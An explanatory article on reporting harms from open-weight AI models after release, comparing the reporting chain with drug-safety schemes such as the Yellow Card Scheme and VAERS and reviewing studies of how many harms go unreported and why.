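# Reporting harms from open-weight AI models after release, and the problem of underreporting

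## What harm reporting is, and what changes when a model's weights are released

Harm reporting means collecting accounts from people who suspect that a product in general use has hurt somebody. Drug regulators have relied on it since the 1960s. Governments and researchers now want something similar for artificial intelligence, but it is unusually hard to arrange for open-weight models.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, or it can publish them so that anyone can download, run, change and share the model. A model with published weights is called open-weight, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,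 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples.

Users may run a modified version of a released model, called a derivative. People make derivatives by training a model further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with other models, or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. Model hubs are websites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, that host originals and derivatives for download. A downstream developer is a person or firm that builds a product or a derivative from someone else's model.

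The other terms come mostly from drug safety. A harm report is a notice to a developer, a hub or an authority that someone suspects a product of causing harm; in medicine, it is called an adverse event report. Passive reporting means collecting reports as they arrive, without searching for cases. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, use "passive" even when the law requires companies to report, because the authority still waits for the reports to come in. Active surveillance means searching a defined population or data source, such as a hospital's records, for cases, whether or not anyone has complained. Either method may yield a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is worth investigating. Exposure is how much a product is used, and it is needed to turn a count of harms into a rate.

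### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1956 and in Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it strongly for morning sickness, and by 1960 it had reached 46 countries. Doctors in Germany reported the first babies with malformed limbs in 1959, but the manufacturer denied any link to the drug. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, an official British review by Jeremy Metters's steering committee (2004), gives an estimate of 10,000 eventual cases worldwide, over 500 of them in the UK.

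The important warnings about thalidomide came from individual doctors. In 1961 an Australian, Dr McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* that the rate of malformations, which he put at 1.5% of all births, was up to 20% when the mother had taken the drug in pregnancy. Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting in Germany. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* notes that McBride's letter had all the elements of a modern harm report. Thalidomide was withdrawn from the German market on 27 November 1961 and from the British market five days later, more than two years after the first cases.

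Britain had no formal system at the time for monitoring the safety of medicines. A doctor who saw one strange case had no obvious place to send it, and nobody held enough cases to notice that they matched. The government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in June 1963. On 4 May 1964 its chairman, Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country and asked for prompt details of "any untoward condition in a patient" that drug treatment might have caused. The reply cards were yellow, hence the Yellow Card Scheme. Dunlop asked for suspicion and not proof, and promised that the committee would keep reports confidential and that nobody would use them for disciplinary purposes. Nearly 500,000 reports came in over the next forty years. At first only doctors and dentists could report; by the scheme's fiftieth anniversary, as MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary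 forum* records, patients, parents and carers could do so too. (MHRA is the British medicines regulator.)

Other countries built their own schemes, and in 1968 ten of them began pooling reports in a World Health Organization programme, which had 165 member countries by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. The United States had largely escaped thalidomide, but in 1962 Congress required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the research on American drug reports uses the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), whose data the FDA moved to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026. The seven older databases that AEMS replaces together received about 6 million reports a year, according to *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool* (FDA, 2026), but that figure covers vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, food and tobacco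 as well as drugs.

European guidance treats a drug report as valid if it contains an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected drug and at least one suspected reaction, according to *Evaluation of a simplified pharmacovigilance tool for general practitioners*, a French study. These minimal requirements allow people to report early suspicions, but they also let in many errors. FDA warns users of its database that it contains duplicates, that nobody has verified the contents, and that the patient's illness or another drug may explain the event. Nobody can calculate how often a reaction occurs from reports alone, because some reports are mistaken, an unknown number of real reactions are never reported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

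### The reporting chain

Six things have to happen before a harm becomes a report that a developer can use:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. They link it to AI (in medicine, to a drug).
3. They link it to a particular model.
4. They know where to report it.
5. They send a report.
6. The report reaches the developer in usable form.

A harm reaches the developer only if all six steps succeed. If p₁ is the chance that somebody notices a given harm, and each later p is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have, then the share of harms that reach the developer is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. To use invented figures, if every step succeeds 80% of the time, about 26% of harms reach the developer, and if every step succeeds half the time, under 2% do. If the chance of success at any one step is near zero, the product is too. A simpler reporting form, which helps at step five,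 therefore does nothing for a harm that nobody has traced to a model.

A patient taking a quinolone antibiotic may develop pain in her heel tendon, a reaction that Yellow Card reports helped to identify in 1995. She will notice the pain but may not link it to the drug, since tendons hurt for many reasons. Spontaneous reporting depends on somebody making that link, as *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview centred on Oman, points out. Her doctor knows what he prescribed, and the product's name is on the box. *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's advice to the public, asks people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible. British family doctors have known where to report since at least 1986, when Yellow Cards were added to their prescription pads. The report goes to a regulator whose staff can ask the doctor for missing details, and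 a manufacturer that hears of the case has a legal duty to pass it on. Even so, critics have complained since the scheme began that doctors report only a small proportion of reactions.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, gets a dangerous answer and falls ill, and the model's developer runs the service itself. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example, with OpenAI as the developer, host and application provider. The first two steps are no easier than with the antibiotic, and may be harder, because no doctor stands between the user and the product. The steps from the third on are easier. The product's name is on the screen, and one company is the obvious place to complain. If that company has kept the conversation, it can check what the model wrote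 and look for similar exchanges with other users, which is active surveillance and needs no further reports. When another firm builds the application, it is less obvious where to complain. A learner using Duolingo Max, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, may think only of Duolingo, but both the application developer and the model's host still receive usage data.

Finally, suppose the same person gets the same bad answer from a derivative on a private laptop. She knows that she was using AI, but identifying the model is harder. The file she downloaded may be one person's compressed copy of another person's fine-tuned version of a company's release, and the fault could have entered at any stage, or in the software that runs the file. Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,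 so the original developer may get a complaint about behaviour that its own release never showed. She could write to that developer, to the maker of the derivative or to the hub, and has no particular reason to choose one. If she does write, no company has a log to check her account against, so the developer needs her to supply the exact file, the settings and the prompt.

One advantage of open weights is that a downloaded file stays the same, so anyone with a copy, including an outside researcher, can try to reproduce a reported failure. With a hosted model, the developer may have changed it since the failure occurred. But a confirmed fault is harder to repair in an open-weight model. A company that hosts its model can correct it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a new version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that users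 will adopt it.

### What the developer can no longer see

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They list "loss of visibility for developers" first among the misuse risks. They write that once the weights are out, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, and there is no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute the model. A developer might find this conclusion convenient, since it is hard to blame a company for what it cannot see, but it is also an awkward admission for a company that wants to keep releasing weights.

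Bengio and colleagues say, more mildly, that monitoring open-weight models is "more difficult" than monitoring closed ones, and that once weights are public it can be hard to tell legitimate from malicious use.

How much visibility is lost depends on where the model runs. Stein and colleagues point out that many arrangements for running open-weight models still involve a host, such as a cloud provider that offers the model as a service or an application developer that runs it on rented servers. The host receives and processes usage data, but it is not the original developer, and its customers may expect it to keep the data private. On privately owned hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, and collecting usage data at scale becomes very difficult. Neither the framework nor the *International AI Safety Report* measures how use divides between these settings. Both argue from how downloading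 works, which establishes that the developer loses its direct view of use but not how much others can still see.

Tse and colleagues suggest watching how people abuse comparable closed models, examining the derivatives that hubs host publicly, and sharing early warnings between organisations. They concede that these indirect substitutes do not close the gap. Developers can also embed an identifying mark in a model so that others can recognise its derivatives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares this to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a determined person can evade it, and identifies getting distribution platforms to build it in as the main obstacle. Tse and colleagues think oversight now happens at the hubs, but caution that a model's use restrictions do not reliably carry over when somebody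 uploads a derivative.

Even for models they consider safe enough for full release, Tse and colleagues ask developers to monitor the impact through "available feedback channels". Developers have no usage logs to consult, so this largely means waiting for people to write in.

### Three kinds of harm

In all three walk-throughs, a product failed the person using it. That person saw the output, suffered the consequences and has a motive to complain. If the model was downloaded, she may also be the only one with the evidence.

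Other harms fall on third parties who never used the model. Stein and colleagues mention recruiters who screen CVs with AI systems that may discriminate based on applicants' names. A rejected applicant sees only the decision, so she may not know that she was harmed or that a model was involved. The recruiter knows which software the firm uses but has not been harmed and may notice nothing wrong. The knowledge needed for the first three steps of the chain is split between two people who have no reason to share it.

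Another category is deliberate misuse by somebody who wants to hide it, such as scams, blackmail, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The victim is usually a third party here too, so the categories overlap, but the recruiter is merely unaware, whereas this user has every reason to keep the model's identity secret. On a hosted service, the developer's monitoring might catch such a user without any report. The developer cannot monitor a private machine, and the output may not reveal its origin because, as Tse and colleagues explain, people can run open-weight models without the watermarks that a hosted service can add, or strip out those that developers build into the weights.

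Governments designed drug reporting mainly for the first kind of harm. In his letter, Dunlop asked about a patient under treatment, and a valid report still requires a patient. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, finds that all five define a serious event in nearly the same words: death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital, lasting disability, a birth defect or another important medical event. Doctors see and record these events, but the list does not include a lost job or a faked photograph.

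Thalidomide fits the pattern imperfectly, since the children it injured had never taken the drug. But their mothers had, and a medical history could connect the drug to the injuries. A rejected job applicant has no comparable record connecting them to a model on a recruiter's computer. Drug safety's lessons about underreporting should therefore apply best to people harmed by their own use of a model. The comparison is weakest for concealed misuse, because Dunlop's promise of confidentiality could reassure a doctor who feared blame for a bad prescription but gives a blackmailer no reason to come forward.

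## Studies that count how many harms go unreported

A reporting system's own files contain only reported harms, so nobody can tell from them how many it misses. Researchers therefore make a second, fuller count. They search intensively for harms in a defined group of patients, for example by reading hospital records or questioning a sample of doctors, and then check how many of the harms they found had been reported to the system. If they found F harms and R of those had been reported, the system's capture, meaning the share reported, is R/F, and the underreporting rate is 1 − R/F.

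Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, studied underreporting at four Swiss hospitals. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious drug reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. After a patient is discharged, hospital staff assign a standard code to each diagnosis, and some codes indicate that a drug caused the illness. The researchers used these codes to find suspected cases among admissions from the second half of 2023. They read 814 charts, stopping once they had confirmed 200 admissions caused by drugs, and estimated that the four hospitals have roughly 500 such admissions a year. Between 2018 and 2022, the same hospitals sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year.

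That puts the reporting rate below 4%. The real figure is probably lower, since the 18 reports include reactions that did not lead to an admission. One record year, 2021, also raised the average with 62 reports, so the other four years must have averaged about seven. The estimate of 500 is uncertain too. It is extrapolated from six months at three hospitals and two months at the fourth, and the codes miss any reaction that the treating doctor did not attribute to a drug. In addition, 56 of the 200 confirmed cases were acute poisonings, for example with benzodiazepines. The Swiss regulator wants reports of these, but a doctor may well regard them as overdoses rather than side effects. Earlier Swiss studies, which Weber and colleagues cite, found that doctors had reported 3% to 12% of drug-related admissions.

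### The 94% figure

The number usually quoted for underreporting comes from Hazell and Shakir's systematic review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They looked for every study that gave a numerical estimate, regardless of method or location, and found 37 studies from 12 countries, with 43 estimates between them. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

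Those two percentages describe very different systems. A system that misses 82% of harms receives reports of 18%, while one that misses 98% receives reports of 2%, a ninefold difference. A quarter of the results fell below this range and another quarter above it. The 94% is therefore the median of scattered local results obtained by different methods, and there is no reason to think that they all estimate one underlying quantity.

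Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in underreporting between general practice and hospitals overall, but the two settings seemed to differ in how they treated serious reactions. In five of the ten general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions but 80% for the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions stayed at 95%. In 19 studies that each followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%, meaning that about six in seven cases still went unreported.

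The review is twenty years old and predates most online reporting. Hazell and Shakir asked for research on whether internet forms and direct reports from patients would help. Newer national figures are scarce. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, an analysis of reports from 2012 to 2021, notes that Germany has no current estimate of how much its doctors and patients leave unreported.

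### Why the fuller count is also uncertain

The underreporting rate depends as much on F as on R, and F depends on how hard people look for cases. For example, smallpox vaccination sometimes inflames the heart muscle, and several groups have counted these cases in different ways. *Myocarditis and pericarditis recovery following smallpox vaccine 2002–2016*, a study of the American military health system, gives a rate of 13.8 cases per 100,000 people vaccinated, based on reports to the national vaccine system. Surveillance programmes run by the Defense Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found 11.7 and 51.9 per 100,000. Researchers who tested people after vaccination, using electrocardiograms and blood markers of heart injury, found between 78.3 and 345.6 per 100,000.

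Comparing 13.8 with each of these rates gives an underreporting rate of 73% against the CDC programme, 82% against the lowest of the testing studies and 96% against the highest. The Defense Department's programme found a lower rate than the reporting system did, so that comparison shows no underreporting. The groups studied were not identical, and electrocardiograms pick up mild inflammation that a patient might never notice, so part of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. Even so, the underreporting rate for this vaccine can be high or low depending on which of several defensible denominators is used.

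The count assumed to be more complete can be the smaller one. In *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006) compared British hospital statistics for 1996 to 2000 with Yellow Cards about reactions that had led to a hospital stay. They matched the two sets by time, place and disease terms, not patient by patient. Across twenty types of reaction, the number of cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital records, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%. There were generally too few cards, but a ratio of 168% means that the hospital records must also have missed or miscoded many deaths.

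Two 1998 studies of family doctors differ far more than this. In England, *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) used questionnaires that a research unit had sent to doctors who prescribed any of ten new drugs. The doctors listed 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had sent Yellow Cards for 275 of them, or 9%. In Spain, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Alvarez-Requejo, Carvajal and Bégaud, 1998) asked 146 family doctors, who looked after about 149,000 people, to record every reaction during a short intensive survey. The study compared the results with a year of ordinary reports from a region of 2.5 million people and estimated one report for every 1,144 reactions, an underreporting rate of 99.9%.

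The hundredfold gap between the Spanish and English results probably comes at least partly from what each study counted, not only from how diligent the doctors were. The Spanish survey included old drugs and mild complaints that a doctor would normally soon forget. The English study covered only new drugs, for which the authorities had asked doctors to report everything, and only reactions that the doctor later wrote on a form. Martin and colleagues also relied on doctors who returned the questionnaire. They thought these doctors were at least as likely as others to send Yellow Cards, in which case 9% is, if anything, too high.

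### Later American estimates

In *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Alatawi and Hansen (2017) examined FAERS, the American database of drug side-effect reports. For a set of known side effects, they divided the number of reports by an estimate of how many people used the drug, taken from surveys of outpatient care. They then compared the result with the rate expected from drug labels, reference databases and published papers, without searching for individual cases.

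For statins, which lower cholesterol, FAERS held between about 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the side effect. The range was 0.002% to over 100% for biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, and 20% to over 100% for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, whose effective dose is close to a toxic one. Counting only serious events in these last two groups, Alatawi and Hansen found roughly 20% to 33% of the minimum number they expected.

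A capture above 100% cannot be correct. The expected rate may have been too low, or the surveys may have missed some users. FAERS may also have contained duplicates, or reports of illnesses that the drug had not caused. When researchers compare two rates instead of tracing individual patients, R is no longer a subset of F, and false reports can make a system that misses many harms look complete.

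The best American figures concern vaccines. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many cases of anaphylaxis (a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves) reach VAERS, the national passive reporting system for vaccines. It compares VAERS with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination records to medical records at several large healthcare organisations, so researchers can find cases whether or not anybody suspected the vaccine. After the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for instance, the Datalink recorded 5.14 cases of anaphylaxis per million doses and VAERS recorded 1.31, or about 25% as many.

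| Condition | Vaccine | Share captured by VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Anaphylaxis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis | Shingles (live) | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 24% |
| Anaphylaxis | Chickenpox | 21% |
| Anaphylaxis | Pneumococcal | 13–27% |
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal flu | 13% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | HPV | 64% |
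| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2009 pandemic flu | 15–55% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% |

These capture rates are much higher than 6%, and those for anaphylaxis are fairly consistent except for the pandemic vaccine, for which the authorities had campaigned to get doctors to report. Some of the other figures could easily have come out differently. The 64% for HPV vaccine rests on a single case of Guillain-Barré syndrome among 2.8 million doses in the Datalink, and one more case would have halved it. The two figures for pneumococcal vaccine come from separate reviews of the same reporting system. The review that gave 13% counted only cases that a doctor had diagnosed or that met a formal definition, while the review that gave 27% counted any report containing the right search terms.

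Among men aged 17 to 44, VAERS captured an estimated 55% of Guillain-Barré cases after the pandemic flu vaccine in the military and 15% among civilians. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may account for the difference. The estimates rest on very few reports (five and eight), but if they are roughly right, the share of cases reported depends on the institution around the patient as well as on the harm.

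Miller and colleagues also cite an estimate made by a different method, capture-recapture, which doesn't need a complete count of cases. Researchers take two incomplete lists of cases and see how far they overlap. For example, if a hospital search found 50 cases and 20 of them were also in the reporting system, the system would have captured 40% of those cases, and presumably about 40% of all cases. An American study from 2001 used this method for intussusception, a bowel obstruction that an early rotavirus vaccine could cause, and estimated that the reporting system had captured 47% of cases. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. If the worst cases tend to appear on both, the overlap is too large and the method overestimates the share of cases the system captures.

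### Which harms get through

Severe harms are more likely to be reported than mild ones, at least at the extremes. According to Miller and colleagues, an older comparison found that VAERS captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The Spanish survey also estimated a higher reporting rate for severe reactions, with one report for every 605 severe reactions and one for every 1,209 mild ones, but the estimate for severe reactions was too imprecise (151 to 2,431) to establish a difference.

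Novelty may matter more than seriousness. Martin and colleagues sorted the English reactions by whether they were serious and whether the drug's official product information already listed them. Doctors said they had reported 32.1% of the serious unlisted reactions, 10.9% of the serious listed ones and 6.5% of the minor listed ones. The 32.1% is only 26 of 81 reactions, but the pattern makes sense because a doctor who sees a known side effect has little new to tell the authorities. In Spain, underreporting was also lower for recently marketed drugs, at one report per 706 reactions.

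Alvarez-Requejo and colleagues concluded that if doctors mostly leave out mild and familiar reactions, the reports that do arrive will be the ones most useful for discovering new dangers. That seems right, and it is the main reason a system that misses nine harms in ten can still be worth running. The missing reports matter, though, because the doctors in Martin and colleagues' study failed to report two thirds of the serious reactions that were not on the label.

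To report a harm, someone must also recognise that the product caused it. Anaphylaxis usually begins soon after the injection, often while the person who gave it is still in the building. Guillain-Barré syndrome can begin weeks later, and the neurologists and intensive care doctors who treat it rarely give vaccines, so, as Miller and colleagues suggest, they may not know that the patient was recently vaccinated. In the Spanish survey, reports were scarcest for psychiatric disorders (one for every 2,119 reactions) and stomach and bowel disorders (one for every 1,946). Both have many other possible causes, though Alvarez-Requejo and colleagues did not test whether that explained the low reporting.

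Even severe and recognisable harms can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of hospital practice, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Doctors recognise it as a classic drug reaction, yet only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The comparison is imperfect because one figure covers a single hospital and the other a whole country, but it is hard to explain such a wide gap by the nature of the disease.

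### The nearest test for AI

Nobody has yet made such a count for AI in general, because there is no equivalent of the hospital record to search. Self-driving cars are a partial exception. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report any collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and face penalties if they don't. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build largely from press coverage. (They also analysed deepfakes, for which no such official count exists.)

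The database recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Press stories come out late, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

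They then tested whether the database would at least lead to the right broad judgement. For each source separately, they used rules about the level and trend of incidents to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two sources achieved, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

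This failure is partly due to how sparse the database is. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, which the rules put in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state's series had no months in that phase, so more than half the months could not have matched. But even among the remaining 39 months, the two sources agreed in only about 13, based on the paper's percentages.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Abraham and colleagues give the overlapping period as January 2019 to February 2025 and count 85 months, but those dates span 74, so either the period or the count is wrong. They also say California had at least one collision in every month of that period, which contradicts the minimum of 0. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

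More importantly, the two sources do not cover the same events. The state collects reports of any collision by a company testing in California, while the database includes incidents elsewhere and some involving Teslas under human supervision, and it over-represents events that journalists found interesting. Nobody matched individual collisions across the two sources, so dividing 4 by 22 does not show that the press captures 18% of AI harms.

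The low correlation also does not measure what share of collisions the press-based source captured. A source that consistently picked up one collision in twenty would miss 95% of collisions but could still follow the trend, given enough collisions. With at most four incidents a month, chance alone would weaken the correlation even if journalists covered a constant fraction. The study does establish that a count of press-based incidents was a poor guide to the official count, even though the harm is a visible crash, the vehicle has an identifiable operator and journalists are keen to write about it.

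Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about reading the incidents than about counting them. From the database's individual stories, they could identify when the robotaxi company Cruise began operating in California in 2022 and when it stopped in 2023, two events that changed the amount of risk on the roads. They had already plotted the state's figures, so this was not a blind test. But the result fits the experience of drug safety, where McBride's letter about thalidomide was useful long before anyone had a reliable count.

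### Applying the 94% figure to AI

The medical figure may not be a reliable correction factor for reports about open-weight models. If it did apply, and 94% of harms went unreported, the real number would be 1 / (1 − 0.94), or about 17 times the number of reports. A developer with 30 reports about a model would estimate 500 harms.

Reporting rates vary too widely across the medical studies for a developer to use them to estimate total harms from the number of reports it receives. With 30 reports, the two ends of Hazell and Shakir's interquartile range would imply about 170 harms or 1,500. The reporting rate at the Australian skin centre would imply 42, and the Spanish ratio about 34,000. To choose a rate, the developer would need to know which of these settings its users resembled, and in most respects they resemble none of them.

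The calculation also assumes that all the reports are true and that the unreported harms resemble the reported ones. The medical studies contradict the second assumption, since the share of harms that go unreported varies with severity, novelty and how easily people recognise the harm. A multiplier enlarges any bias in the reports. Multiplying by 17 also gives zero for any kind of harm that produces no reports, as may happen when a recruiter's software rejects applicants who never learn that a model was involved.

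One could argue more cautiously that 94% is a minimum for AI systems. This has some merit because the English doctors in Martin and colleagues' study had already noticed the reaction, suspected a drug and knew which one it was. The first three steps of the reporting chain had therefore succeeded before the researchers began to count, and 91% of the reactions still went unreported. A person harmed by an unlabelled derivative may fail at any of those three steps, which would add to the underreporting.

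But the later steps won't necessarily lose as large a share of cases for AI as they did for English doctors in the 1990s. VAERS captured more than half the cases in some groups, and a fault that annoys every user of a popular model might produce complaints within hours. The medical evidence supports only the weaker claim that a large share of cases normally goes unreported, even when a trained professional sees the patient, knows the product and has a form to hand. A small number of reports about an open-weight model is therefore poor evidence that it has done little harm, and it doesn't show how many harms occurred.

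No study appears to have measured an underreporting rate for open-weight models. Abraham and colleagues say that AI incident databases lack data such as reporting rates and figures on how widely people use the systems, and that the databases cannot be used to measure risk without them. To measure a rate, researchers would need records like the Swiss hospitals' diagnostic codes, kept for another purpose and covering everyone in a defined population. The records would also have to show when a model was involved and which one.

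## Why people do not report, and what trials show can change it

In 1976 the British physician W.H.W. Inman published a list of attitudes that he thought kept doctors from reporting drug reactions. Researchers call them the "seven deadly sins" and still use them to classify their findings, although later writers have added to the list and disagree about which seven were in the original.

### What health professionals and patients say

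*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries in which doctors, pharmacists, nurses and other health workers gave their reasons for not reporting. The review matched these reasons to an expanded version of Inman's list. For each of the main reasons, the table gives the number of studies that mentioned it and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

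| Reason | What it means | Studies (of 65) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising the reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 56 | 38% |
| Lethargy | No time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 30 | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
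| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 22 | 34% |
| No form | Having no report form to hand | 22 | 37% |
| Fear of liability | Fear of ending up in a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after a report | 6 | 29% |
| Ambition | Keeping cases back to publish them | 2 | 16% |

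Ignorance ranks first partly because the category is so broad. It includes doctors who mistake a reaction for a symptom of the disease, doctors who have never heard of the reporting scheme, and doctors who think only serious reactions should be reported. These doctors fail at different steps of the reporting chain and need different help.

The reasons also rank differently in the last two columns. Only a third of the studies mentioned the lack of a form, but where it came up, respondents cited it about as often as ignorance. The number of studies that mention a reason depends partly on what the researchers thought to ask. Fear of liability appeared in 29 of 45 studies in the same group's 2009 review but in only 19 of 65 in the new one. This does not necessarily mean that doctors have become less afraid, because the older studies came mainly from Europe and the newer ones mainly from Asia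 and Africa.

Instructions and a shorter form might reduce ignorance and lethargy, but they would help less with diffidence, insecurity and indifference. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (2024), a philosophical paper, connects these three to value judgments about evidence. A doctor who waits until she is certain is treating a false alarm as worse than a missed reaction. Dunlop asked doctors to report mere suspicions to try to get them to treat the missed reaction as worse.

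Many patients do not report drug reactions because they do not know they can. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies of patients' views. Of the 15 that dealt with barriers, 14 found that people knew little about reporting. In the seven studies that measured this, an average of about 75% of participants did not know they could report to anybody, ranging from 44% in Portugal to 94% in one British survey. Others had heard of a scheme but thought reporting was the doctor's job, or expected the reaction to pass and saw no point. In two British surveys, 62% and 86% of respondents thought only serious reactions were worth reporting.

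Patients' most common motive for reporting was to spare others the same experience, which seven of the ten studies on motives mentioned. Some reported because their doctor had dismissed the problem. Many also wanted a response. In one British study, 32% of participants expected feedback on their report, although only 1.9% said that a lack of detailed feedback might put them off reporting again.

Surveys like these can't establish that attitudes are the main determinants of underreporting, although García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that they are. The number of studies that mention a reason shows how often it comes up, not how many reports it prevents. Doctors who report every month may also say they are short of time, so researchers have to compare people who reported with people who did not to find out whether time makes the difference. Only three of the 65 studies did so. None described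 the people who ignored the questionnaire, who may well be the least interested in reporting. Respondents may also find it easier to admit to being busy than to being afraid of blame. And they can't explain why they didn't report a reaction they never noticed, so the surveys provide little information about the first steps of the chain.

### Fifteen attempts to raise reporting

Experiments avoid several of these problems because researchers can change something and count the reports that follow. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 15 studies with about 62,000 participants. Twelve of the studies were in Europe, and most were in large hospitals. Eight were randomised trials. Six were interrupted time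 series, which tracked the number of reports before and after a change, without a comparison group. The other study compared hospital units that were not randomly assigned.

In the table below, a ratio of 3 means three times as many reports as under usual practice. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| What the researchers tested | Studies | Ratio of reports | Certainty |
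|---|---|---|---|
| Education session, reminder card and report form | 5 randomised | 3.00 (1.53–5.90) | Low |
| Discharge form with added questions on drug reactions | 1 randomised | 2.06 (1.11–3.83) | Low |
| Letters or emails | 2 randomised | 1.28 (0.42–3.91) | Very low |
| Incentives combined with fines or education | 2 time series | 4.29 (0.32–56.76) | Very low |
| Government rules plus financial incentives | 1 time series | 1.43 (0.54–3.79) | Very low |
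| Forms in bulletins and prescription pads, or links in patient records | 2 time series | 1.95 (1.33–2.85) | Very low |
| Redesigned electronic system for medication errors | 1 time series | 1.80 (1.15–2.80) | Very low |
| Pharmacist looking for cases on the ward | 1 non-randomised | 11.07 (6.24–21.38) | Very low |

Education has the best support, but Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as low. The results of the five trials differ widely, and four of the trials took place in the same 15 hospital areas of northern Portugal, so they are not fully independent. In-person group sessions seemed to work better than phone calls of three to eight minutes. Workshop attendance ranged from 27% to 81%. Almost all the studies found that the effect lasted no more than six months, and in *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal*, a trial with 1,467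 pharmacists, it lasted up to four months. Shalviri and colleagues suggest that organisers might have to repeat the sessions every six months.

Not every programme has worked. Another review, *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, includes an Israeli trial in which doctors and nurses had five months of staff visits, lectures, distance learning and posters. Afterwards they scored 2.87 on a questionnaire about their reporting behaviour, compared with 2.48 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

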